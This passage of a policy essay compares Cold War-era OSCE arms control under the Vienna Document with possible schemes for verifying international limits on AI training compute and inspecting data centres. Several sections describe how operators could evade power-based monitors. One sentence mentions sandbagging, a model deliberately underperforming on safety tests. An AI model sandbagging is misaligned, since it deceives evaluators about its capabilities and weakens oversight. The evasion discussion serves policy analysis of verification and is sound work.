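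The first reissue under that provision fell due in 2016. By then the forum had adopted four Vienna Document Plus decisions, all in 2012 and 2013. Russia had proposed two of them, including the one on smaller exercises. An American delegate explained in U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *Reissuing the Vienna Document 2011* (2016) that the new edition would only have added these decisions, which were already in force. Russia still refused to agree to the reissue. The special meeting on 9 November ran from 10.05 to 10.40, according to its journal, OSCE's *Séance spéciale du Forum pour la coopération en matière de sécurité* (2016).

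Russia argued that paragraph 152 requires the states to hold a meeting but does not determine its result. This reading is defensible because a body that works by consensus can hardly guarantee in advance that everyone will agree. But the meeting's stated purpose is to reissue the document, and Russia did not object to applying the decisions that the new edition would have contained.

Russia's main reason for opposing a new edition was political. It said a new edition would falsely signal that all was well in European security while NATO was pursuing a policy of military containment against Russia. It also said that the 2011 edition had caused legal difficulties by taking effect one day after adoption, and that other states should have proposed a remedy in 2012 or 2013. Russia did not explain the difficulties, but they may have been real, because a rule that applies almost at once gives a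 defence ministry little time to change its own regulations.

In its *EU Statement on reissuing the Vienna Document 2011* (2016), the European Union called the reissue a technical matter and proposed reviewing paragraphs 151 and 152 to keep it from being blocked again. The states did not find a solution in time, and Russia blocked the reissue again on 20 October 2021 (*EU Statement on reissuing the Vienna Document 2011*, 2021). The UK Delegation to the OSCE, in its *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom*, accused Russia of choosing to "renege on its obligations". Under the five-year schedule, another reissue is due by the end of 2026.

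Neither failure changed what states had to do. When a state blocks an amendment, the old text and the later decisions stay in force until a new edition replaces them.

### The package of 2019

On 23 October 2019 Germany announced a much larger revision in the forum, with 32 sponsors. The German Federal Foreign Office now counts Germany and 33 co-sponsors, made up of all the NATO members plus Sweden, Finland, Georgia and Ukraine, so a few probably joined later. The United States listed the main changes, and the German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany presents proposals to the OSCE on adjusting the Vienna Document* (2019) describes them similarly. Neither government gave new figures in its public statement.

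| Subject | Present rule | Change proposed in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a land exercise | From 9,000 troops | Lower threshold |
| Observers at a land exercise | From 13,000 troops | Lower threshold |
| Inspections a state must accept | 3 a year | Modest increase |
| Evaluation visits a state must accept | 1 to 15 a year | Modest increase |
| Size of teams | Up to 4 for an inspection | Modest increase |
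| Large no-notice exercises | Notice when they begin, observers only after 72 hours | More information about them |
| Unusual military activity | Written questions and meetings | Rapid, impartial fact-finding as well |

Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for Zapad 2017. Lowering the observation threshold from 13,000 troops to 12,700 would have entitled every participating State to send observers to the declared part of that exercise, although the hosts could have declared a smaller number.

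Russia rejected the package at the same meeting. It cited NATO's troops in the Baltic states, Poland and Romania, NATO's new storage sites in the east, and an American bomber flight over the Black Sea, and said it saw such steps as preparations for an offensive. It also said the Vienna Document could not be modernised separately from the rest of conventional arms control, which had broken down. It would consider changes only if NATO countries gave up their "unfriendly policies", respected Russia's interests and restored normal military relations.

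Russia said that the existing document generally gave states the information they needed in the meantime, and that Russia would continue to brief them voluntarily on its snap checks and smaller exercises. The United States opposed voluntary measures as a substitute, because some states would not carry them out and others would do so unequally.

None of Russia's objections concerned a particular threshold or quota, and the Americans pointed out that larger teams had originally been a Russian idea. The sponsors said they were open to amendments, but amendments could not have met Russia's demand for a different NATO policy. Russia also had an unstated reason to object, since it would have had to give up more than most of the sponsors. The Security and Human Rights Monitor, a website that covers the OSCE, noted that Western proposals were aimed at snap exercises and at exercises just below 13,000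 troops, both of them Russian practices.

Shakirov thought the deadlock would harm Russia too, since the document gave it information about NATO's forces. He suggested that Moscow agree to small Vienna Document Plus decisions without calling them modernisation. The forum could have put such decisions into effect on the day it adopted them.

### Why dropping ratification did not help

A treaty amendment that every party must ratify can fail when governments negotiate it or later in their parliaments. Changing a political document avoids the risk and delay of ratification, but governments must still reach consensus. According to the UK Government's *OSCE Annual Security Review Conference UK opening statement*, 45 participating States supported modernisation at the OSCE's ministerial meeting in Tirana in December 2020. That is nearly four-fifths of the membership, but the text was not changed.

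Majority voting would probably not have helped much, because an outvoted Russia could have ignored the new rules and no court could have ordered it to comply. Under consensus, each government has at least accepted every rule it is later accused of breaking. The sponsors of the 2019 package could have applied it among themselves without consensus, but they would have gained new information only about one another's armies.

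The United States most recently called for modernising the Vienna Document on 11 March 2026. In the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *U.S. Statement for the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2026), the diplomat Dave Haugen listed this among the OSCE reforms that Washington supports, but proposed no specific changes. He expected transparency and verifiable commitments to help rebuild trust "after hostilities end", which suggests that the United States does not expect a new text while the war in Ukraine continues. Russia has since questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in future arms control, which makes an early agreement even less likely.

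### Extra visits between neighbours

Chapter X of the Vienna Document covers additional measures that neighbouring states agree among themselves. They usually add an extra inspection or evaluation visit each year, outside the ordinary quota.

If a small country's quota is a single evaluation visit a year, a distant country may use it up in January, leaving none for a worried neighbour. A bilateral agreement guarantees the neighbour an extra visit of its own, and it can also oblige a state to accept a second inspection by the same country in one year.

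Slovakia told the forum in 2019 that its agreement with Ukraine had been "an invaluable complement" to the Vienna Document and had improved relations between the two countries. In 2012 it had joined the other members of the Visegrad Group (Czechia, Hungary and Poland) in a regional agreement on military contacts. Such agreements are easiest to reach between countries that do not expect to fight each other. They also require inspectors and money. Slovakia takes part in checks abroad only as a member of international teams, and it complained that states had been cutting their verification staff and budgets for several years.

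These measures have continued after Russia's departure. The German Federal Foreign Office included bilateral measures among those that states were still carrying out in December 2025.

### The Dayton agreements

The most demanding regional measures resulted from the Dayton peace accords, signed in December 1995. The accords ended the fighting in Bosnia and required the former enemies to negotiate two arms control agreements with the OSCE's help. The negotiators used the Vienna Document and the CFE Treaty as models.

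The parties concluded the first agreement in Vienna on 26 January 1996, under Article II of the accords' annex on regional stabilisation. It applied only within Bosnia, where the Bosniak-Croat Federation and Republika Srpska, the Serb entity, had separate armies. They agreed to exchange data, announce exercises and admit inspectors, much as states do under the Vienna Document. The parties ended the agreement in 2004, when Bosnia was bringing its armies under a single command.

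The second agreement, signed in Florence on 14 June 1996 under Article IV, also covered Croatia and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (then Serbia and Montenegro). It set ceilings on tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The agreement is legally binding, yet it entered into force on the day the parties signed it. Governments can therefore bring a binding agreement into force at once, at least when a peace settlement already obliges them to conclude one.

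The Dayton accords also dealt with the problem of the veto by setting fixed limits that would apply automatically if the parties failed to agree on ceilings within 180 days. Yugoslavia could keep 75 per cent of the weapons it then held, and Croatia and Bosnia could each have 30 per cent of that Yugoslav total, a ratio of 5:2:2. Bosnia's share would be split two to one between the Federation and Republika Srpska. A party therefore had little to gain by blocking the talks, whereas a state that blocks an amendment to the Vienna Document keeps the existing rules.

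By late 1997 the parties to the Florence agreement had destroyed about 6,600 heavy weapons. The OSCE has counted more than 830 inspections under the agreement over three decades, or about 28 a year. That is roughly seven a year for each of today's four parties (Bosnia, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia). The usual estimates for the Vienna Document work out to two or three inspections and evaluation visits a year for each state in the zone.

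Haugen praised the Dayton limits as "enforceable" in his March 2026 speech. A NATO-led force of about 60,000 troops was in Bosnia in the first year to enforce the military terms of the peace, but the Vienna Document has never had anything comparable to enforce it.

In Article V, the accords also called for talks on a wider military balance in and around the former Yugoslavia, but set no limits that would apply if those talks failed. Twenty countries took part, and in 2001 they agreed on a list of voluntary measures.

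## What an AI monitoring arrangement would declare and inspect

The Vienna Document sets its thresholds by numbers of troops and heavy weapons, while most proposals for international rules on AI set theirs by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. To train a large model, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to repeatedly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training runs that use more operations have generally produced more capable models. Governments can also track chips more easily than data or algorithms, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips and a large collection of them needs a great deal of electricity and cooling.

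Some governments have already set such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and a 2023 American order required reports above 10²⁶ until it was revoked in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that both relied on figures that developers reported themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found four proposals for international agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

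### The European measures and their AI counterparts

| European measure | AI counterpart | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an exercise | Notice of a training run above a threshold | Governments could exchange notices now, but checking them needs more research |
| Annual calendar | Large runs and new data centres planned for the next year | Possible now, and satellites can check large building sites |
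| Annual data on forces | Location, power supply and chips of each large data centre | Possible now, while a full chip registry needs some engineering |
| Evaluation visit | A count of the chips at a declared site | Possible now |
| Short-notice inspection | Entry to a site that the inspecting state chooses | Entry is possible now, but reliable checks on what the chips compute are not |
| Request for explanation | Questions about unexplained computing activity | Possible now |

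A notice could name the developer, the sites, the number and type of chips, the planned dates and the expected number of operations. The state where the chips are located would send it, even for a foreign company's run, just as the host state announces an exercise by foreign troops. The state would need the legal power to get this information from the company. A developer may extend a run that is going well, so a state would have to give notice if an unannounced run approached the threshold. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count the chip-hours each customer uses and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

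A calendar of training runs would probably be unreliable, because developers change their plans often and would not want rivals to know their release dates. Data centres take much longer to build than models take to train, so a calendar of construction would be more useful.

Governments would learn a good deal from the yearly data. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres for only about 15 per cent. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks on the location, owner and use of exported chips that could be in place in about a year. They expect private companies and auditors to do much of the checking because the American export control agency lacks staff.

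An evaluation visit would check these declarations at a single site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests reading the chips' unique identifiers and comparing the site's power use with what the declared chips should draw. Inspectors could read a random sample of the identifiers. If 1 per cent of the listed entries were false, a sample of 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The sample would not reveal chips missing from the list, but a site that declared 100,000 chips and ran 120,000 would use about a fifth more power than expected.

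Requests for explanation need no new technology. A government could ask why a site's power use had suddenly doubled or who had bought a large shipment of chips, and expect an answer within 48 hours. But it might not get a useful answer, as Ukraine found in 2022.

### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips at one site, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. The site then completes 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The site would draw around 100 megawatts.

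| Time limit in the Vienna Document | Operations the site completes in that time | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours to answer an inspection request | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5% |
| 36 hours from request to entry | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.2% |
| 48 hours of inspection | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.9% |
| 42 days' notice | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 145% |

The notice period is six weeks, and the run takes four. Other governments would hear of the run 71 days before it ended, which would give them time to ask questions. But the developer would have to settle its plans six weeks before starting.

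The inspection deadlines are short enough for inspectors to examine a run of this size before it ends. If the developer gave no notice and another government became suspicious after a week, inspectors could enter on the ninth day and finish on the eleventh, with about 18 days of the run left. But a run of 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, would take the same site only 69 hours and would be over before anyone asked to inspect it.

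### Faster chips, better algorithms and divided runs

Faster chips shorten the training run or let a smaller site complete it. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which can keep the run below the threshold. If chips became four times as fast and algorithms needed a quarter of the operations, the site in the example could train an equally capable model in 43 hours, which is shorter than one inspection.

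Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but this would bring much smaller sites under the rules. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of what is visible from outside, and assumes the same chips as before.

| Chips at the site | Power | Largest run in 29 days | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 10²⁶ | Very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁵ | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
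| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁴ | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10²³ | Nothing distinctive, since the equipment fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them. That figure rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that if sites are actively concealed, nobody can rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would therefore be very hard to enforce against a government that had not declared some of its chips.

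The Vienna Document's thresholds can be changed only by consensus. An AI agreement with the same rule could be out of date within two or three years. It would need a threshold that falls automatically, or a technical body with authority to change the threshold.

A developer could also divide the run among ten sites with 10,000 chips each. If the links between them barely slowed the run, it would still take about 29 days, but each site would perform only 10²⁵ operations. A rule that applied a threshold of 10²⁶ to each site separately would require no notice. The agreement would have to add up all the operations that go into one model, much as the Vienna Document counts troops under one command. Outsiders would find it as hard to prove that the sites were training one model as to prove that troops were under one command. With a quota of three inspections a year, foreign teams could visit at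 most three of the ten sites.

Developers have not yet shown that they can divide the largest runs this way without losing much speed. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections, though leading models are far larger. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that divided training will become practical, and therefore argue that an agreement on AI development must cover small data centres too. Their assumption seems safer for an agreement that governments intend to keep for decades.

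### What inspectors could measure

Inspectors can recognise a tank division through binoculars, but they cannot tell by looking around a data centre whether its chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. An operator can also stop a run within moments of receiving an inspection request, leaving no visible trace on the machines. Inspectors therefore need measurements or records from before their arrival.

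A data centre's power use is one source of evidence. In most large training runs the chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that measures a whole data centre. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it detected 87 per cent of runs within a day, and in a small experiment that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train the model. The results are promising, but the method has not been tested at a real data centre. The meter also detects the rhythm rather than training itself, so other repetitive work could set it off.

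Measurement of single chips is more advanced. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA chip while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference (using a finished model to produce answers) and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chip's built-in sensors instead. Their method was about 98 per cent accurate, but only 43 per cent accurate against the disguise that was hardest to detect. The operator's own software reports these readings, so the operator could falsify them.

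Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor only on permitted work. Inspectors would record the permitted work on the operator's chips and later flag anything different. In a test on one chip, the monitor caught all 188 periods of training that alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted and give no sign that anything is wrong.

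Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place, because the energy per operation depends on the precision of the numbers and on the data. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a 25-fold difference between the operations that used the least and the most energy on one type of chip. They calculate that an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41 per cent of a machine's capacity behind its declared work without using a suspicious amount of energy. That figure would fall to 5.9 per cent if inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions were in place.

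Even 5.9 per cent is a lot at a large site. If the same percentages applied to the 100,000 chips in the example, a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 days with 41 per cent of capacity and about 196 days with 5.9 per cent. This calculation is pessimistic because it counts any arithmetic, whether or not it would help to train a model. But it suggests that power meters would need to be combined with other checks.

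Ansari rated twenty methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. Physical inspection and rough monitoring of power use are ready now. On-chip counters that record the number of operations, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still need research. The counters could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough to matter. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious work. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre.

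Some proposals make up for weak inspection instruments with a permanent presence on site. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provides for continuous on-site checks and requires operators to switch off their chips where the checks cannot give enough assurance. This is closer to the INF Treaty's resident inspectors than to a 48-hour visit, and governments and companies would find it much harder to accept.

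### Checking a declaration without seeing the model

Inspectors under the Vienna Document can count tanks without going inside them, so a host can protect its secrets by closing certain places. In a data centre, the machines that hold the evidence of what the chips did also hold the model weights and the developer's methods, so an operator that closed the machines to inspectors would also withhold most of the evidence.

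Harack and colleagues propose letting computers examine the secret material and tell the inspectors only the result. A version for training runs could work as follows:

1. During the run, the operator regularly saves the code, the training data and the current weights. It gives the inspectors a hash of each record, a short string of characters calculated from the contents. The inspectors cannot work out the contents from the hash, and the operator cannot later change the record without producing a different one.
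2. After the run, the inspectors choose some of the records at random.
3. The operator loads those records into a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and helped to secure. The computers there confirm that the records match the hashes, repeat short stretches of the training and compare the results.
4. The inspectors learn whether the results matched the declaration, and nothing else leaves the building.

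Repeating a thousandth of the run in the example would take 1,000 similar chips just under three days. That is longer than a 48-hour inspection, but the check could happen after the inspectors had left.

No such neutral data centre exists, and building one that rival intelligence services would both trust is probably the hardest part of the plan. Repeating a calculation does not always give exactly the same result, so the two sides would have to agree on how much difference to allow. The procedure checks only work that an operator has declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat undeclared work as a separate problem, consisting of hidden use of known data centres and use of undeclared ones.

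For known sites, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The device would hash all the traffic, and inspectors could later demand a sample of the original data for checking at a secure facility. They calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand. An operator could still secretly train a model, but would find it hard to get the finished model out. The device is still a design, but they think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

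Monitoring instruments could reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models, and even users' text. A power sensor in a data centre might therefore reveal far more than the inspectors had agreed to look for. The Stockholm Document listed the equipment inspectors could bring, and an AI agreement would need a similar list, with limits on how finely each sensor could measure. Governments would also argue about who should supply the sensors, as the Stockholm negotiators argued about whose aircraft the inspectors should use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, suggests keeping all confidential data inside the monitored site, even if it is encrypted, and using parts already on the market.

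Ordinary restricted areas would still be useful. A company could bar inspectors from rooms that contain no AI chips. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors have no reason to go near it.

A neutral data centre could also test finished models, for example for whether they give useful help with making a biological weapon. Governments would want to keep some questions secret so that developers could not prepare a model for them. But confidential testing depends on the quality of the tests, and Baker and colleagues describe existing ones as limited. A model may also perform badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence than a correct count of tanks.

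### Activity that a training threshold misses

A threshold for training runs covers only part of what makes AI more capable. Ansari lists several ways to improve a model without a new run above the threshold, including training an existing model further, copying abilities from a larger one and giving a finished model more computing time for each answer. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary users. They acknowledge that an advanced model might be dangerous even when it runs on far fewer chips.

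AI agents that do AI research are a larger gap. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, such as writing code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. If the site in the example ran research agents for a year, it would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly thirteen times the threshold, but would have no training run to announce. The agents might discover an algorithm that let their owner train a much better model with far less computing, and that training run could fall below the threshold.

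The detection methods would not help much here. Running agents is inference, so a sensor that distinguishes training from inference would correctly classify the work as inference. Kimpson's monitor would probably not raise an alarm either if the operator had declared inference as its normal work. The agents' experiments would include some training, but each run could be small.

An agreement could require companies to report how they divide their computing among training, customers and internal research, and to announce large increases in the research share. Network records might support such a report, because a site that serves customers constantly sends out answers, while agents that work for their owner may send out very little. A rule would also have to set a limit between a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug and a thousand agents that redesign a training method, which would be difficult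 because both are uses of AI for research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check limits on research directly, and warns that governments could misuse the methods.

People may be a better source of information about research than power meters. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews simpler and closer to being ready than the technical methods, though they are unsure how well either would work. An employee can explain what a group of agents is trying to achieve, which no sensor can measure. But whistleblowing works best when many people know about a violation, and a company that hands more of its research to agents needs fewer staff who know what the agents are doing.

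## Whether governments could promise AI inspections without a treaty

When governments accepted inspections in 1986, they promised access to armies they commanded. Private companies train most advanced AI models in data centres they own or rent. A government that promised to admit foreign inspectors would therefore need the companies' consent, unless a law, contract or licence required them to grant access.

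### Legal authority in the United States

The US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away. The Court allows exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, but AI is not one of them.

International inspectors already visit private companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, they inspected about 240 industrial sites a year. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but inspectors' access to American companies also depended on a domestic law, which Congress did not pass until October 1998. Under that law, officials first ask for the owner's consent and apply to a judge for a warrant if the owner refuses.

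A political promise of AI inspections would need a similar law to bind an unwilling company. Congress did not have to approve the 1986 Stockholm Document because it was not a treaty. It would have to vote on the AI inspection law, though that vote would be easier to win than one on a treaty. A treaty needs 67 senators if all 100 are present, while an ordinary bill usually needs 60 senators to end debate and a majority in the House of Representatives.

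Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would have the government evaluate advanced models and let it block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to inspection because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The other two are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

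Evaluators who work for the American government would not reassure China. A law that admitted foreign inspectors would have to protect trade secrets, settle the inspectors' legal immunity and deal with export controls. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, so a Chinese inspector might need a licence to look at some of the equipment.

### Consent, contracts and licences

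Without a new law, the American government could still arrange some visits, most simply by asking companies to agree. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A company could agree to foreign testers in the same way, but it could withdraw consent when a visit became inconvenient. The government could also make access a condition of a contract, for example when it buys AI services or leases federal land for a data centre, but this would bind only companies that wanted the contract.

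American officials have already visited Chinese companies under export licensing. In 2004 the two countries' commerce ministries exchanged letters on visits to firms that had bought controlled American goods. Officials check whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. China often delayed the visits, and in October 2022 the United States announced it would tighten export rules for any company it could not visit within 60 days. By December it had completed enough visits to clear about two dozen Chinese companies.

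This precedent is useful because it involves the two leading AI powers and private companies, without a treaty. But the visits give China no right to inspect American companies, and the pressure works only while Chinese firms want the goods. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that China is trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, American licences will be less effective for gaining access to Chinese data centres.

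### Europe and China

The European Union has the clearest legal power over AI companies. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations in training. This closely resembles the notice that armies give of exercises, except that it goes to a regulator rather than to foreign governments.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the act lets the Commission examine a model through a software interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. A developer could comply without letting anyone into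 a data centre. The act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so lawyers disagree about how far the Commission's powers extend to models that companies use only internally.

The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A political agreement could build on this by having European officials do the checks and pass the results to other governments. That would avoid admitting foreign inspectors, but the other governments would have to trust the Commission.

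China's difficulty is almost the reverse of America's, because access would be much harder for foreign inspectors than for the government. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to cooperate with official inspections and to explain their training data and algorithms when asked. They cover services offered to the public in China, not purely internal research, but few Chinese companies would refuse the government access. The Data Security Law of 2021, however, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and China's broad laws on state secrets and espionage would make any company cautious about foreign visitors. The government could approve a visit, but an outsider would find it hard to know what officials had told the company to hide.

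### Existing AI commitments

Governments and companies have made several commitments on AI without a treaty. The table shows what role each gives to officials from another country.

| Commitment | Who made it | Main promise | Role of foreign officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Cooperate on the risks of advanced AI | None |
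| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | Review, test and supervise military AI | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | Publish safety frameworks and hold back models that are too risky | None by right |
| Joint testing by national institutes, since 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at first, without China | Test models together | Testing, with the company's consent where the model is not public |
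| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Warn each other of serious AI incidents | None |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | United States and China | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | None |

The Bletchley Declaration began a series of international summits, but it contains no specific duty that a government could be caught breaking. The summits also lost some political support when the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025.

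The Seoul commitments were more exact. Companies promised to publish, by the Paris summit, a framework describing the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. By March 2025 the evaluation group METR had counted a dozen companies with published policies, so the promise did affect what companies disclosed. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has kept to them. The text mentions evaluation by outside bodies and home governments only "as appropriate".

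Joint testing comes closest to an inspection. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. British officials thus examined unreleased American models without a treaty. But the companies chose which models to provide and on what terms, so the testers were more like observers at an announced military exercise than inspectors who choose where to look.

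### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments discussed AI again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) was optimistic, crediting the visit with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. The specialists whom Stanford University's DigiChina project consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would deliver.

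Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese governments' announcements. The two match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where China uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

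The incident channel resembles the Vienna Document's rule on hazardous military incidents but is less developed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the AI channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

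Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Bessent said afterwards that humans would be involved in any major military operation. The Shenzhen understanding limits how armies may use AI but gives neither side a way to check, unlike the Stockholm Document, which provided for checks but did not limit weapons. Human involvement would be very hard to verify anyway, because a commander who approves a machine's every suggestion within two seconds is still formally in charge.

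### Companies' calls for evaluators and a slower pace

American companies have also made voluntary safety commitments to their own government, seven in July 2023 and eight more that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The Trump administration completed a voluntary framework for evaluating models in August 2026, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Tests cannot do much to reassure a foreign government if their standards are secret.

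On 29 September 2026 six companies and President Trump signed a further voluntary accord. Its terms include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", which is weaker than "politically binding" in the European sense because the companies made no promise to other states.

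Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for AI companies to host evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. He also called for governments and industry to control the pace of development, and for coordination with China alongside continued export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, reports that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators and proposes that Congress require them. It also calls for speed limits on AI that builds better AI, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

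Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed some of its own training. Such a delay costs a company money, so it is some evidence of sincerity. But a rival in Beijing cannot confirm the delay, and embedded evaluators could help only if the rival trusted them.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call, but that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

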